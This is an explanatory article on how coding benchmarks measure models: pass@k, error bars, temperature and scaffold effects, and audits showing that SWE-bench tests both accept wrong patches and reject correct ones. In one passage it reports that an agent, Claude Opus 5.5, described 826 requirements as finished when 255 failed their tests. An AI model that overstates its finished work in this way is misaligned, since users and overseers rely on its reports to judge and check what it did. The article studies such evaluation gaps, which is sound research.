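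A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. In the benchmark, hidden tests identify it, but a programmer asking for a new function doesn't have those tests. Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex they had trained further on self-contained functions. With 100 attempts per problem, it wrote at least one passing program for 77.5% of HumanEval problems. When they instead picked one of the 100 without running the tests, choosing the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, 44.5% passed. A single attempt passed 37.7% of the time.

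Testing programs on a few worked examples can recover much of the accuracy lost by submitting only one program instead of many. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports an experiment that generated 1,000 programs for each introductory APPS problem and kept those that passed the three worked examples in the description. A program picked from those that remained passed all the hidden tests on 22.8% of problems, close to the 25.0% on which at least one of the 1,000 did. The 22.8% figure appears in the paper as "filtered pass@1", although it requires generating 1,000 programs per problem.

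Neither statistic measures performance on a series of different tasks that build on each other. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 consecutive requests in real projects. The agents completed 95% of requests given separately, but 51% of chained requests. Requests failed about twice as often when they followed an undetected mistake. Telling agents when their work was wrong and letting them try one repair raised the completion rate for chained requests to 59%.

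### How precise a score is

A benchmark score is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary set of similar tasks. If each of n tasks gets a 0 or a 1 and the average score is s, the standard error is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. At 90% on HumanEval's 164 tasks, the standard error is 2.3 points and the interval is about ±4.6 points. At 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is about ±3.5. On small samples it becomes very wide. The percentages in *PersonaCodeBench* imply that it used 19 tasks from SWE-bench-Live, so the best score there, 57.9%, has an interval of roughly ±22 points.

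Two models' intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly better, because both models attempted the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each task and computing the standard error of those differences. Suppose that on HumanEval both models solve 140 problems, only model A solves another 8, only model B solves another 3, and neither solves the remaining 13. Model A leads by 90.2% to 87.2%. Treating the scores as unrelated gives an interval of ±6.8 points around the 3-point lead, while using the per-task differences gives ±3.9. The narrower interval still includes zero, so the lead could easily be luck.

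The formula assumes that tasks are independent. When tasks come in groups, a model that does well on one task in a group will probably do well on the others, so the benchmark provides less information than the same number of independent tasks would. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for the correlation between scores within a group. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

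He didn't test this on code, but SWE-bench is an obvious candidate because all its tasks come from 12 projects. With so few groups, though, the corrected error would be rather uncertain. Repeated attempts at one task also form a group, so counting 10 attempts at each of 500 tasks as 5,000 separate results would make a score look far more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that applies these corrections to benchmark results.

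Scores also vary when the same agent repeats the same tasks. Across the 12 set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Papers often report gains of that size from single runs. A researcher needs about 9 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs of each to detect a 1-point improvement.

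More runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. For one run, Miller's formula gives Devstral-2's score of 63.5% an interval of ±4.2 points. The score's standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, so averaging ten runs narrows the interval only to about ±3.7. Repeated runs are worth the money for finding out which of two agents does better on these particular 500 tasks, but they do much less to show how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

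### A Bayesian alternative

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a direct estimate of p, the probability of success on each task. Before any attempts, the method treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts, the best estimate of p is (c + 1)/(n + 2). With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.33, and there is a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.11 and 0.61. The method then averages the estimates over all tasks and calculates an interval for that average. If two models' intervals overlap on a leaderboard, it declares neither the winner.

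To test it, they ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems and counted the runs needed for the ranking to settle. On one set, the Bayesian ranking took about 44 runs on average, while pass@2, pass@4 and pass@8 took about 70. On two of the sets, the pass@k rankings often never settled.

The result is weaker evidence for Bayesian statistics than it seems. Hariri and colleagues prove that, with no prior information, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, which is pass@1. The stability therefore comes from measuring single-attempt success instead of success in several attempts. They also used the ranking by average accuracy after 80 runs as the correct one, which favours methods that measure the same thing. Model Y in the example above is better than model X for a user with five attempts and a way to check them, but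 a ranking by average accuracy would not show this, however many runs it used.

The intervals are more useful, especially on small benchmarks, where the ordinary formula can produce impossible values such as a score above 100%. The method also handles graded results, so an evaluator could separate programs that fail one test from programs that don't run. But the experiments didn't include any code, and the rule about overlapping intervals doesn't account for the gain from comparing two models task by task.

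### Temperature, prompts and agent software

A model's score also depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each token. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. For a mid-sized version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps when the model has 100 attempts, because near-copies of a wrong answer add nothing. A paper that uses a single temperature for every k will therefore understate some of the model's scores.

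Evaluators sometimes set the temperature to 0 to get repeatable results, but the results still vary. Models run on hardware that does many calculations in parallel, and small rounding differences can change which token ranks highest. Bjarnason and colleagues found two runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens, after which one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole folder and solved the task. Overall, scores varied from run to run about as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended settings.

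Lowering the temperature can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2's hardly changed. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise even when the average score stays the same. If a model has a 60% chance of solving one question and a 40% chance of solving another, at temperature 0 it may always solve the first and always fail the second. The score then depends more heavily on which questions the benchmark includes, and repeating the run can't average that out.

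Results also depend on the prompt. Chen and colleagues added a worked example to each APPS description to show Codex the expected format. They also found that Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The difference was bigger for larger models. One explanation is that a model trained to continue text will follow buggy code with more buggy code.

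For repository tasks, the agent software may affect scores most. This software, often called a scaffold or harness, gives the model its tools and passes the results back. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with a minimal scaffold that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote themselves, but 34.9% with another scaffold, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which had trained with R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's score was about twice DeepSWE-preview's with the minimal scaffold, but nearly the same with R2E-Gym. A SWE-bench score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together, and comparisons between models need the same scaffold or, failing that, the best available one for each.

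Some leaderboards now require more than one run. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, requires at least five public trials of every task.

### Partial credit and complete tasks

All these scores treat a program that fails one test the same as one that fails every test. The alternative is to report the share of tests passed. APPS included both kinds of score, but according to Chen and colleagues, it included the share of tests passed only because the stricter score was very noisy when so few programs passed every test.

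Partial credit can be misleading. On the three tests for the second largest value, a function that always returns `None` passes one. Output C and output D, the one-line version, pass two each, although only D does what the description asked. The share of tests passed also depends on how many tests cover each requirement, since one requirement may have ten tests and another only one.

In repository tasks, most of the tests may pass before the agent has done anything. Counting only fail-to-pass tests, which all fail at the start, avoids crediting the agent for those passes. *SWE-Residual* (2026) examined 165 unfinished attempts that other agents had made at DeepSWE tasks. In 88 of them, only one to three tests still failed. All-or-nothing scoring counts these attempts as zero. But a single failing test can reflect a missing feature, so an attempt with few failing tests may still need a lot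 of work.

The two ways of scoring diverge most on large tasks. Xuan (2026), in *SWE-CoWork*, describes a benchmark of 101 assignments, each in a different real project. The agent works in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, starts from a brief handover note and has to find out from colleagues and records what it should build. Hidden tests then grade the result. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average, and gives these results for the three best of the eleven models:

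| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An assignment is complete only if all its tests pass, which accounts for much of the gap between the two scores. If each test had a 63% chance of passing, independently of the others, an assignment with six tests would have about a 6% chance of passing them all. Real failures aren't independent, since one missing feature can cause several tests to fail, but the gap will still grow as tasks have more parts.

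Giving the agents the complete requirements at the start raised the share of tests passed by about 16 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, but neither completed any more assignments. The share of tests passed is more informative for a researcher who wants to know whether a change is an improvement. With only 8 of 101 assignments completed, counting completed assignments could easily miss a real gain.

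The second is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over an assignment and use the result, particularly because the agents' own reports were unreliable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests. A language model played the colleagues in the simulation, so the results may not apply to an office with human colleagues. This is less of a concern for the trial with complete requirements, because the agents didn't need to ask anyone what to build.

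## Experiments with stronger tests: wrong code that passes

To find out how many wrong programs a test set accepts, researchers can add tests and grade the same programs again. Any fall in the score then comes from the new tests, but the newly rejected programs aren't necessarily wrong. In the running example, a test on [5, 5, 3] rejects output C, which is wrong, while a test on [4] rejects output D, which does what the description asked. Each rejection lowers the score by the same amount.

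People who write extra tests by looking at the reference solution can easily make them so strict that they reject correct code, which researchers call overfitting the reference. The more the tests overfit, the less accurately a fall in score measures false acceptances.

### Contest problems and single functions

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes DeepMind's system for programming contests. The team estimated that the original tests in its dataset, CodeContests, had a false acceptance rate of 62%. It mutated existing test inputs to create up to 200 more tests per problem and, with some filtering, cut the rate to 4%. The new tests still accepted many programs that were correct but too slow.

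The team also found many false acceptances in APPS and HumanEval, even though these benchmarks have simpler problems and the team sampled fewer programs for them, which gives wrong programs fewer chances to pass. A high average number of tests didn't guarantee good coverage, because some problems had far fewer tests than average and some tests checked nearly the same case.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, strengthened HumanEval with a tool called EvalPlus. It prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate difficult new ones. It then mutates these according to their type, for example by raising or lowering a whole number by 1, or by removing or repeating an item in a list. Repeating the last item turns [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 3, 3], on which output C returns 3 instead of 2. EvalPlus runs the reference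 and the model's program on every input and compares the results, so nobody has to write down the expected answers.

To avoid unfair tests, the team gave each problem a contract, a line of code that checks whether an input is valid, such as `assert n > 0`. EvalPlus discards any new input that breaks the contract. In the running example, a contract requiring at least two distinct values would exclude one-item lists, so the new tests would give no further reason to reject output D. A contract doesn't help if the reference solution is wrong, and the team found errors in some of HumanEval's solutions.

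HumanEval+ raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, pass@k fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, scored no higher than ChatGPT on the original benchmark but beat it on HumanEval+.

One error that EvalPlus caught closely resembles the unsorted mutant of the running example. The task was to return the sorted distinct elements that two lists have in common. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then put them into a `set`, which doesn't keep the order. The original tests missed this because their small numbers happened to come out in order. With [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the function returns 8, 1, 6.

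HumanEval+ has remained in use. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) graded all its experiments on it.

### Patches that pass on SWE-bench

Generating tests for a whole code base is harder, because a test may need a database, a configuration or a web request rather than a list of numbers. The first estimates for SWE-bench therefore relied on people or on existing tests. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues read 251 patches SWE-agent had written with GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had still passed.

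SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their pull request, so a patch can break a feature covered by another file and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of each project's test files on the 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. To exclude tests that fail at random, they ran each of those tests 20 times on the reference patch. They also ignored tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

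Next, Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests that pass with the reference patch and fail with the agent's, or the other way round. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches. The researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't tell whether the other 51 were correct.

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. For example, in SymPy, a mathematics library, creating a point with automatic evaluation turned off gave the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" even when the coordinates were ordinary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

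From both steps together, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong. The estimate counts none of the unsettled patches as wrong, so it may be too low. The 29.6% is the share of patches that behaved differently from the reference, although *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the share that were incorrect.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to add new tests to SWE-bench on a large scale. Its tool has GPT-4o find a suitable place in the project's test files and write tests there. The tool flags a task when the reference patch and an agent's patch give different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each flagged case and agreed on whether the original tests had been too weak. This review was the main safeguard against overfitting.

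In one of these tasks, a function that fits curves to data had to handle missing values. The original test had values missing from both x and y. One patch passed that test but stopped with an error on a new test with values missing only from x.

They found weak tests in 26 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 23 of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks. Some tasks are in both, so the total is 36. The new tests rejected 92 of the 584 passing patches (15.7%) for the 26 Verified tasks and 170 of the 599 (28.4%) for the 23 Lite tasks. These percentages cover only tasks already known to have weak tests, so they are weak evidence about the benchmarks as a whole.

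SWE-bench accepted some wrong patches because it misread the test results. It extracts the results from a log, and its log parser missed tests whose entries ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. A corrected parser showed that 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified had failed the original tests. Including patches accepted because of gaps in the tests, the team found 345 wrongly accepted patches.

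### SWE-ABS

Boxi Yu also led a larger effort, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified in two stages.

The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. The model is given the issue, the reference patch and the maintainers' tests, and writes additional tests. It then reviews them for anything tied too closely to the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens it. A separate program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the patched lines or depend on them. If the tests don't run some of these lines, the model writes more tests.

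The second stage looks for faults in code that the tests run but don't detect. For each task, the model writes up to two mutants of the reference patch, which should be subtly wrong but still pass the maintainers' tests. One task concerned a file format for astronomical data in which the word "NO", in any mix of capitals and small letters, marks a missing value. The mutant recognised "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed because the tests contained only the first two spellings. When a wrong mutant also passes the new tests, the model adds a test to catch it.

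Some mutants are equivalent to the reference. If the new tests reject one of these, the tests are too strict, and the model loosens them. Language models cast three votes to decide whether a mutant is equivalent. The results matched the researchers' hand labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

Yu and colleagues then re-graded the 11,041 passing patches of the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), across 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The UTBoost tests had rejected 105 of the same patches, across 10 tasks.

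All 30 agents changed rank:

| Agent | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st → 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd → 1st |
| TRAE (June 2025) | 75.2% | 58.0% | 7th → 18th |
| Sonar Foundation Agent | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8th → 2nd |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20th → 11th |

The reshuffle exaggerates how much the scores changed. The original scores of all 30 agents lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small changes were enough to move an agent several places. The team also re-graded 29 models that used the same minimal tools and had original scores from 8% to 74%, and none moved more than three places. Weak tests seem to matter a lot when comparing two leading agents, but much less when telling a strong model from a weak one.

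SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark, but its tests were no better. The best agent had solved 45.89% of the full set. On a sample of 150 tasks, stronger tests lowered the average score by 16.46 points.

### How many of the rejected patches are wrong

Despite the precautions, some of the SWE-ABS tests overfitted to the reference patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found this problem in 53 tasks. In one, the reference patch for the testing tool pytest shortened displayed values to 42 characters, and a generated test required that limit even though the issue didn't mention one. The team corrected the tests for these tasks, and the results above include the corrections. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total.

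A later recheck suggests that SWE-ABS still misjudges some patches. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used SWE-ABS verdicts on Django patches to measure how well AI reviewers spot bad code. They rechecked the verdicts against written rules and judged 8 of 60 rejected patches correct and 3 of 30 accepted patches wrong. Of the 8 rejected patches they judged correct, seven had failed over a detail such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message, and one had failed because the test itself was broken. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software relies on AI review, so they have some interest in verdicts that agree with AI reviewers. But they set the rules before rescoring and checked every patch, including those on which the reviewers had agreed with SWE-ABS.

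They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checked. For the 52 patches still rejected, it answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14. No person has repeated this exercise. A patch can also be wrong even when the answer is no, because an issue about one bug seldom lists all the features that the fix mustn't break.

The number of wrong patches still depends on what counts as wrong. In the main SWE-ABS example, the reference patch converts a database password to text before passing it on. The new test supplies a number as the password, and 25 patches fail it. A maintainer might well want that conversion, but someone who asked only for the password to be passed a different way might not notice it was missing. The 19.78% is therefore better read as the share of passing patches that differ from the reference in a way the tests can detect.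 The share that a user would call wrong is probably lower.

### Using variants to find the gaps

Li and colleagues built PROBE, a tool that finds gaps in the existing tests before writing new ones. It makes many small changes to the reference patch, some by fixed rules (replacing `and` with `or`, for instance) and some with a language model. It keeps the variants that behave differently from the reference but still pass the maintainers' tests. PROBE found at least one such variant for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) in SWE-bench Verified. It then has the model write a test that the reference passes and the variant fails.

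The issue in Django task 11276, for example, was a request to change the output of `escape()`, a function that rewrites characters with a special meaning in web pages. An apostrophe would become `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links, and first has to convert such codes back into ordinary characters. The reference patch therefore changes both functions.

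A patch by the agent Trae changed only `escape()`. `urlize()` still looks for the old code, so it can build a faulty link from an address that contains an apostrophe. The patch passed because the maintainers' test checks only the output of `escape()`.

PROBE found the gap without using Trae's patch. It altered the `urlize()` part of the reference patch and the tests still passed, a sign that none of them checked that part. The model then wrote a test that sends text through both functions and checks the finished link, and Trae's patch fails that test.

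To guard against overfitting, PROBE mainly rewrites the reference patch without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discards any test that rejects a rewritten version. A language model also screens out tests that seem tied to the reference's implementation. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests, leaving 1,014 across 211 tasks. Rewriting can't expose every overfitted test, since a version with new variable names would still shorten values to 42 characters.

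The new tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The researchers examined 66 of the 329 newly rejected patches by hand and report that all were invalid, though elsewhere in the paper they mention one ambiguous case. They repeated the whole procedure twice more, and the average drop stayed between 6.2 and 7.1 points.

The estimates for SWE-bench Verified vary widely:

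| Tests added | Passing patches re-graded | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as run by the SWE-ABS team | 11,041 from 30 agents | 1.0% |
| All of the project's own test files (Wang and colleagues) | 877 from 3 agents | 7.8% |
| PROBE (Li and colleagues) | about 3,850 from 10 agents | 8.5% |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 tasks | 11,041 from 30 agents | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, with corrected tests | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% |

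The studies tested different agents, but that explains only part of the difference between their figures. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code starts at 78.8% in both larger studies, then falls to 72.4% with PROBE's tests and 62.2% with SWE-ABS's. The figures near 8% are better supported, because one comes from the maintainers' own tests and the other from tests that had to pass stricter checks. They probably underestimate the true rate, because each set of tests misses errors that another catches. For example, PROBE rejected 329 patches and UTBoost rejected 129 from the same ten agents, but only 14 patches were on both lists.

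### Security patches that only stop the crash

Benchmarks for fixing security bugs often check only whether an input known to crash the program still crashes it. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that, on this test, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, a set of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It also warns that a patch that passes may suppress the crash without fixing the bug, or may break a feature that used to work.

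Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared three ways to grade patches for 112 past bugs from 84 projects: whether the patch stopped the crash, whether it passed the project's existing tests, and whether it passed the tests the developers added with the real fix.

One of the bugs was in PHP, a language for web programming. Its function `range()` returns a list of values between two endpoints, and `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated both endpoints as text when neither was. The developers corrected the condition that decides how to treat the endpoints. A more defensive patch leaves that condition unchanged and gives an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But `range(9.9, '0')` should convert `'0'` to a number and return a list, and the defensive patch makes it give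 an error instead. Only the developers' new test includes that call.

According to the press report *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7, the newest of three Claude models the team compared, stopped the crash in about 90% of cases but passed the developers' new tests in about 61%. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the new tests. Le and colleagues call a patch that hides the crash but damages a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance.

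Some of the patches in that third may be good. The tests come from the developers, and the team changed them only as needed to make them run, so they at least reflect what someone on the project wanted. But the team says such tests may also check coding conventions and design choices, which an agent can't always infer from a bug report. In one case, a correct patch failed only because the agent had added its own test to the file that the developers' test was meant to change.

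### Whether models can write the tests themselves

All the generated tests so far could be checked against a reference patch, because if the reference fails a test, either the test or the reference is wrong. An agent working on a new issue has no reference and often writes its own tests to decide whether its patch is finished. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, examined how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and labelled each one correct or incorrect using the benchmarks' official tests. For each task, they then ran the tests written by 12 agents against all the patches.

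| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is the share of tasks on which a model's tests fail on the original code, pass on the reference patch, and correctly accept or reject every other patch. This standard is strict because an average task has 45 correct patches and 89 incorrect ones, and the team had removed tasks whose bug the models could easily reproduce. The middle columns are more informative about everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught the most wrong patches of the four but rejected half of the correct ones. On the tasks from DeepSWE, they rejected 96.8% of wrong patches and accepted 34.3% of correct ones. An agent that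 relied on such tests would often discard a good solution and keep working.

The labels come from official tests, which is a weakness because much evidence shows that official tests accept wrong code. Lu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using a language model and then a manual review to drop tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to the reference.

A task from the web server Caddy shows the errors that remain. The issue asked for a setting to accept several network addresses, but didn't specify whether their order mattered or what should happen if the setting was empty. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests don't check, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

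## Expert audits of benchmarks: right code that fails

One wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a failing patch does not similarly prove that a test is too strict. The patch may be wrong, or it may be correct and unfairly rejected, and someone has to compare it with the task description to find out. Most of what researchers know about false rejections therefore comes from audits, in which specialists read a benchmark's tasks, tests and reference solutions one by one.

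### The making of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified came from an audit in 2024, when OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for how badly specified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed.

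One task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted an option called `copy` but didn't use it, and asked whether they were missing something. The maintainers decided to deprecate the option, though making it work would also have been a reasonable response. Their test requires a warning that begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and continues for another sentence. They had agreed on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see.

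At least one of the three developers gave a severe rating to the description in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI dropped these tasks and those with other major problems, which removed 68.3% of the total. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the longer ones as it could.

The 61.1% counts every task whose tests at least one of three developers rated as severely unfair, so it is not an estimate of how many tasks had unfair tests. If each developer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, this rule would remove 27% of them. OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Some of that gain may come from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks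 rather than hard ones.

### The audit of 138 tasks

Many unfair tests got through anyway. By February 2026 the best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

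| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests of features the description doesn't request | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

(OpenAI published the percentages, and the numbers of tasks follow from them.)

The task pylint-4551 has an overly strict test. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a tool called Pyreverse that draws diagrams of a program's classes. An issue reported that Pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes by which a programmer declares what kind of value a variable holds. For a class with the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The maintainers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file contains this line:

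```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The test file imports `get_annotation`, a name the issue doesn't mention. If an agent puts exactly the same code into a function called `read_annotation`, Python stops with an error at the import line and runs none of the tests below it. The patch then gets the same grade as an empty one, even if it draws the diagrams correctly.

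The tests for sympy-18199 cover work that the task description doesn't mention. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. In the issue's example, `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)`, 0 belongs in the answer because 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. An agent can add that case in a few lines. But the maintainers' pull request also resolved two other issues and added support for values of p that aren't prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description contains only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

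A longer description would make either task fair. The Pylint task would need only one sentence naming `get_annotation`, and the SymPy task would need the text of the two missing issues. This makes it rather hard to distinguish an overly strict test from an underspecified task, and OpenAI has since changed the terms it uses for the two.

### Why the hard tasks don't give the overall rate

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers judged them correctly, this is the minimum share of flawed tasks, since the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

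The 59.4% can't be applied to those tasks because OpenAI chose the sample from tasks that o3 struggled with, and unfair tests cause failures. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks had unfair tests, and o3 struggled with 80% of these but only 14% of the rest. The audit would then have covered 80 tasks with unfair tests and 56 with fair ones, so about 59% of the sample would have unfair tests, compared with 20% of the benchmark.

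The other 362 tasks may also be flawed. A model can pass an overly strict test every time if it happens to make the same choices as the maintainers or remembers their solution. Weak tests are even less likely to show up in such a sample, because they make a task easier to pass.

Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University used language models to estimate how many tasks in the whole of SWE-bench Verified are overly strict. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, but not the reference patch, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overly strict only if both models answered no. On tasks that earlier human audits and agents' results had settled, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Across the full benchmark, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

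One flagged task is based on an issue about a Django date field that crashes when somebody enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the field returns exactly `"0-0-0"`, a value that doesn't appear in the issue. A fix would fail if it returned the values as entered, as the same field already does for other invalid dates.

The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. This fits the view that flawed tasks were heavily overrepresented in OpenAI's sample. The 23% figure is less certain than the models' accuracy suggests, though, because borderline tasks must be harder to judge and Aggarwal and Hu measured that accuracy mostly on clear-cut ones. For instance, they included a task as a fair example only if all three of OpenAI's developers had found no problem with it and nearly every top agent had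 solved it.

They then had Claude loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Some of these were probably wrong, since looser tests make it easier for wrong patches to pass. When Claude loosened the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed. If all the newly accepted patches were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

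SWE-ABS's stronger tests lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by about 15 points on average. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, but they suggest that SWE-bench Verified wrongly accepts roughly as many solutions as it wrongly rejects. An agent's total score may therefore be roughly right even though the benchmark has misjudged its solutions to many tasks.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

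When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task description lists the requirements and the interfaces of any new code, which should prevent failures like the one in Pylint.

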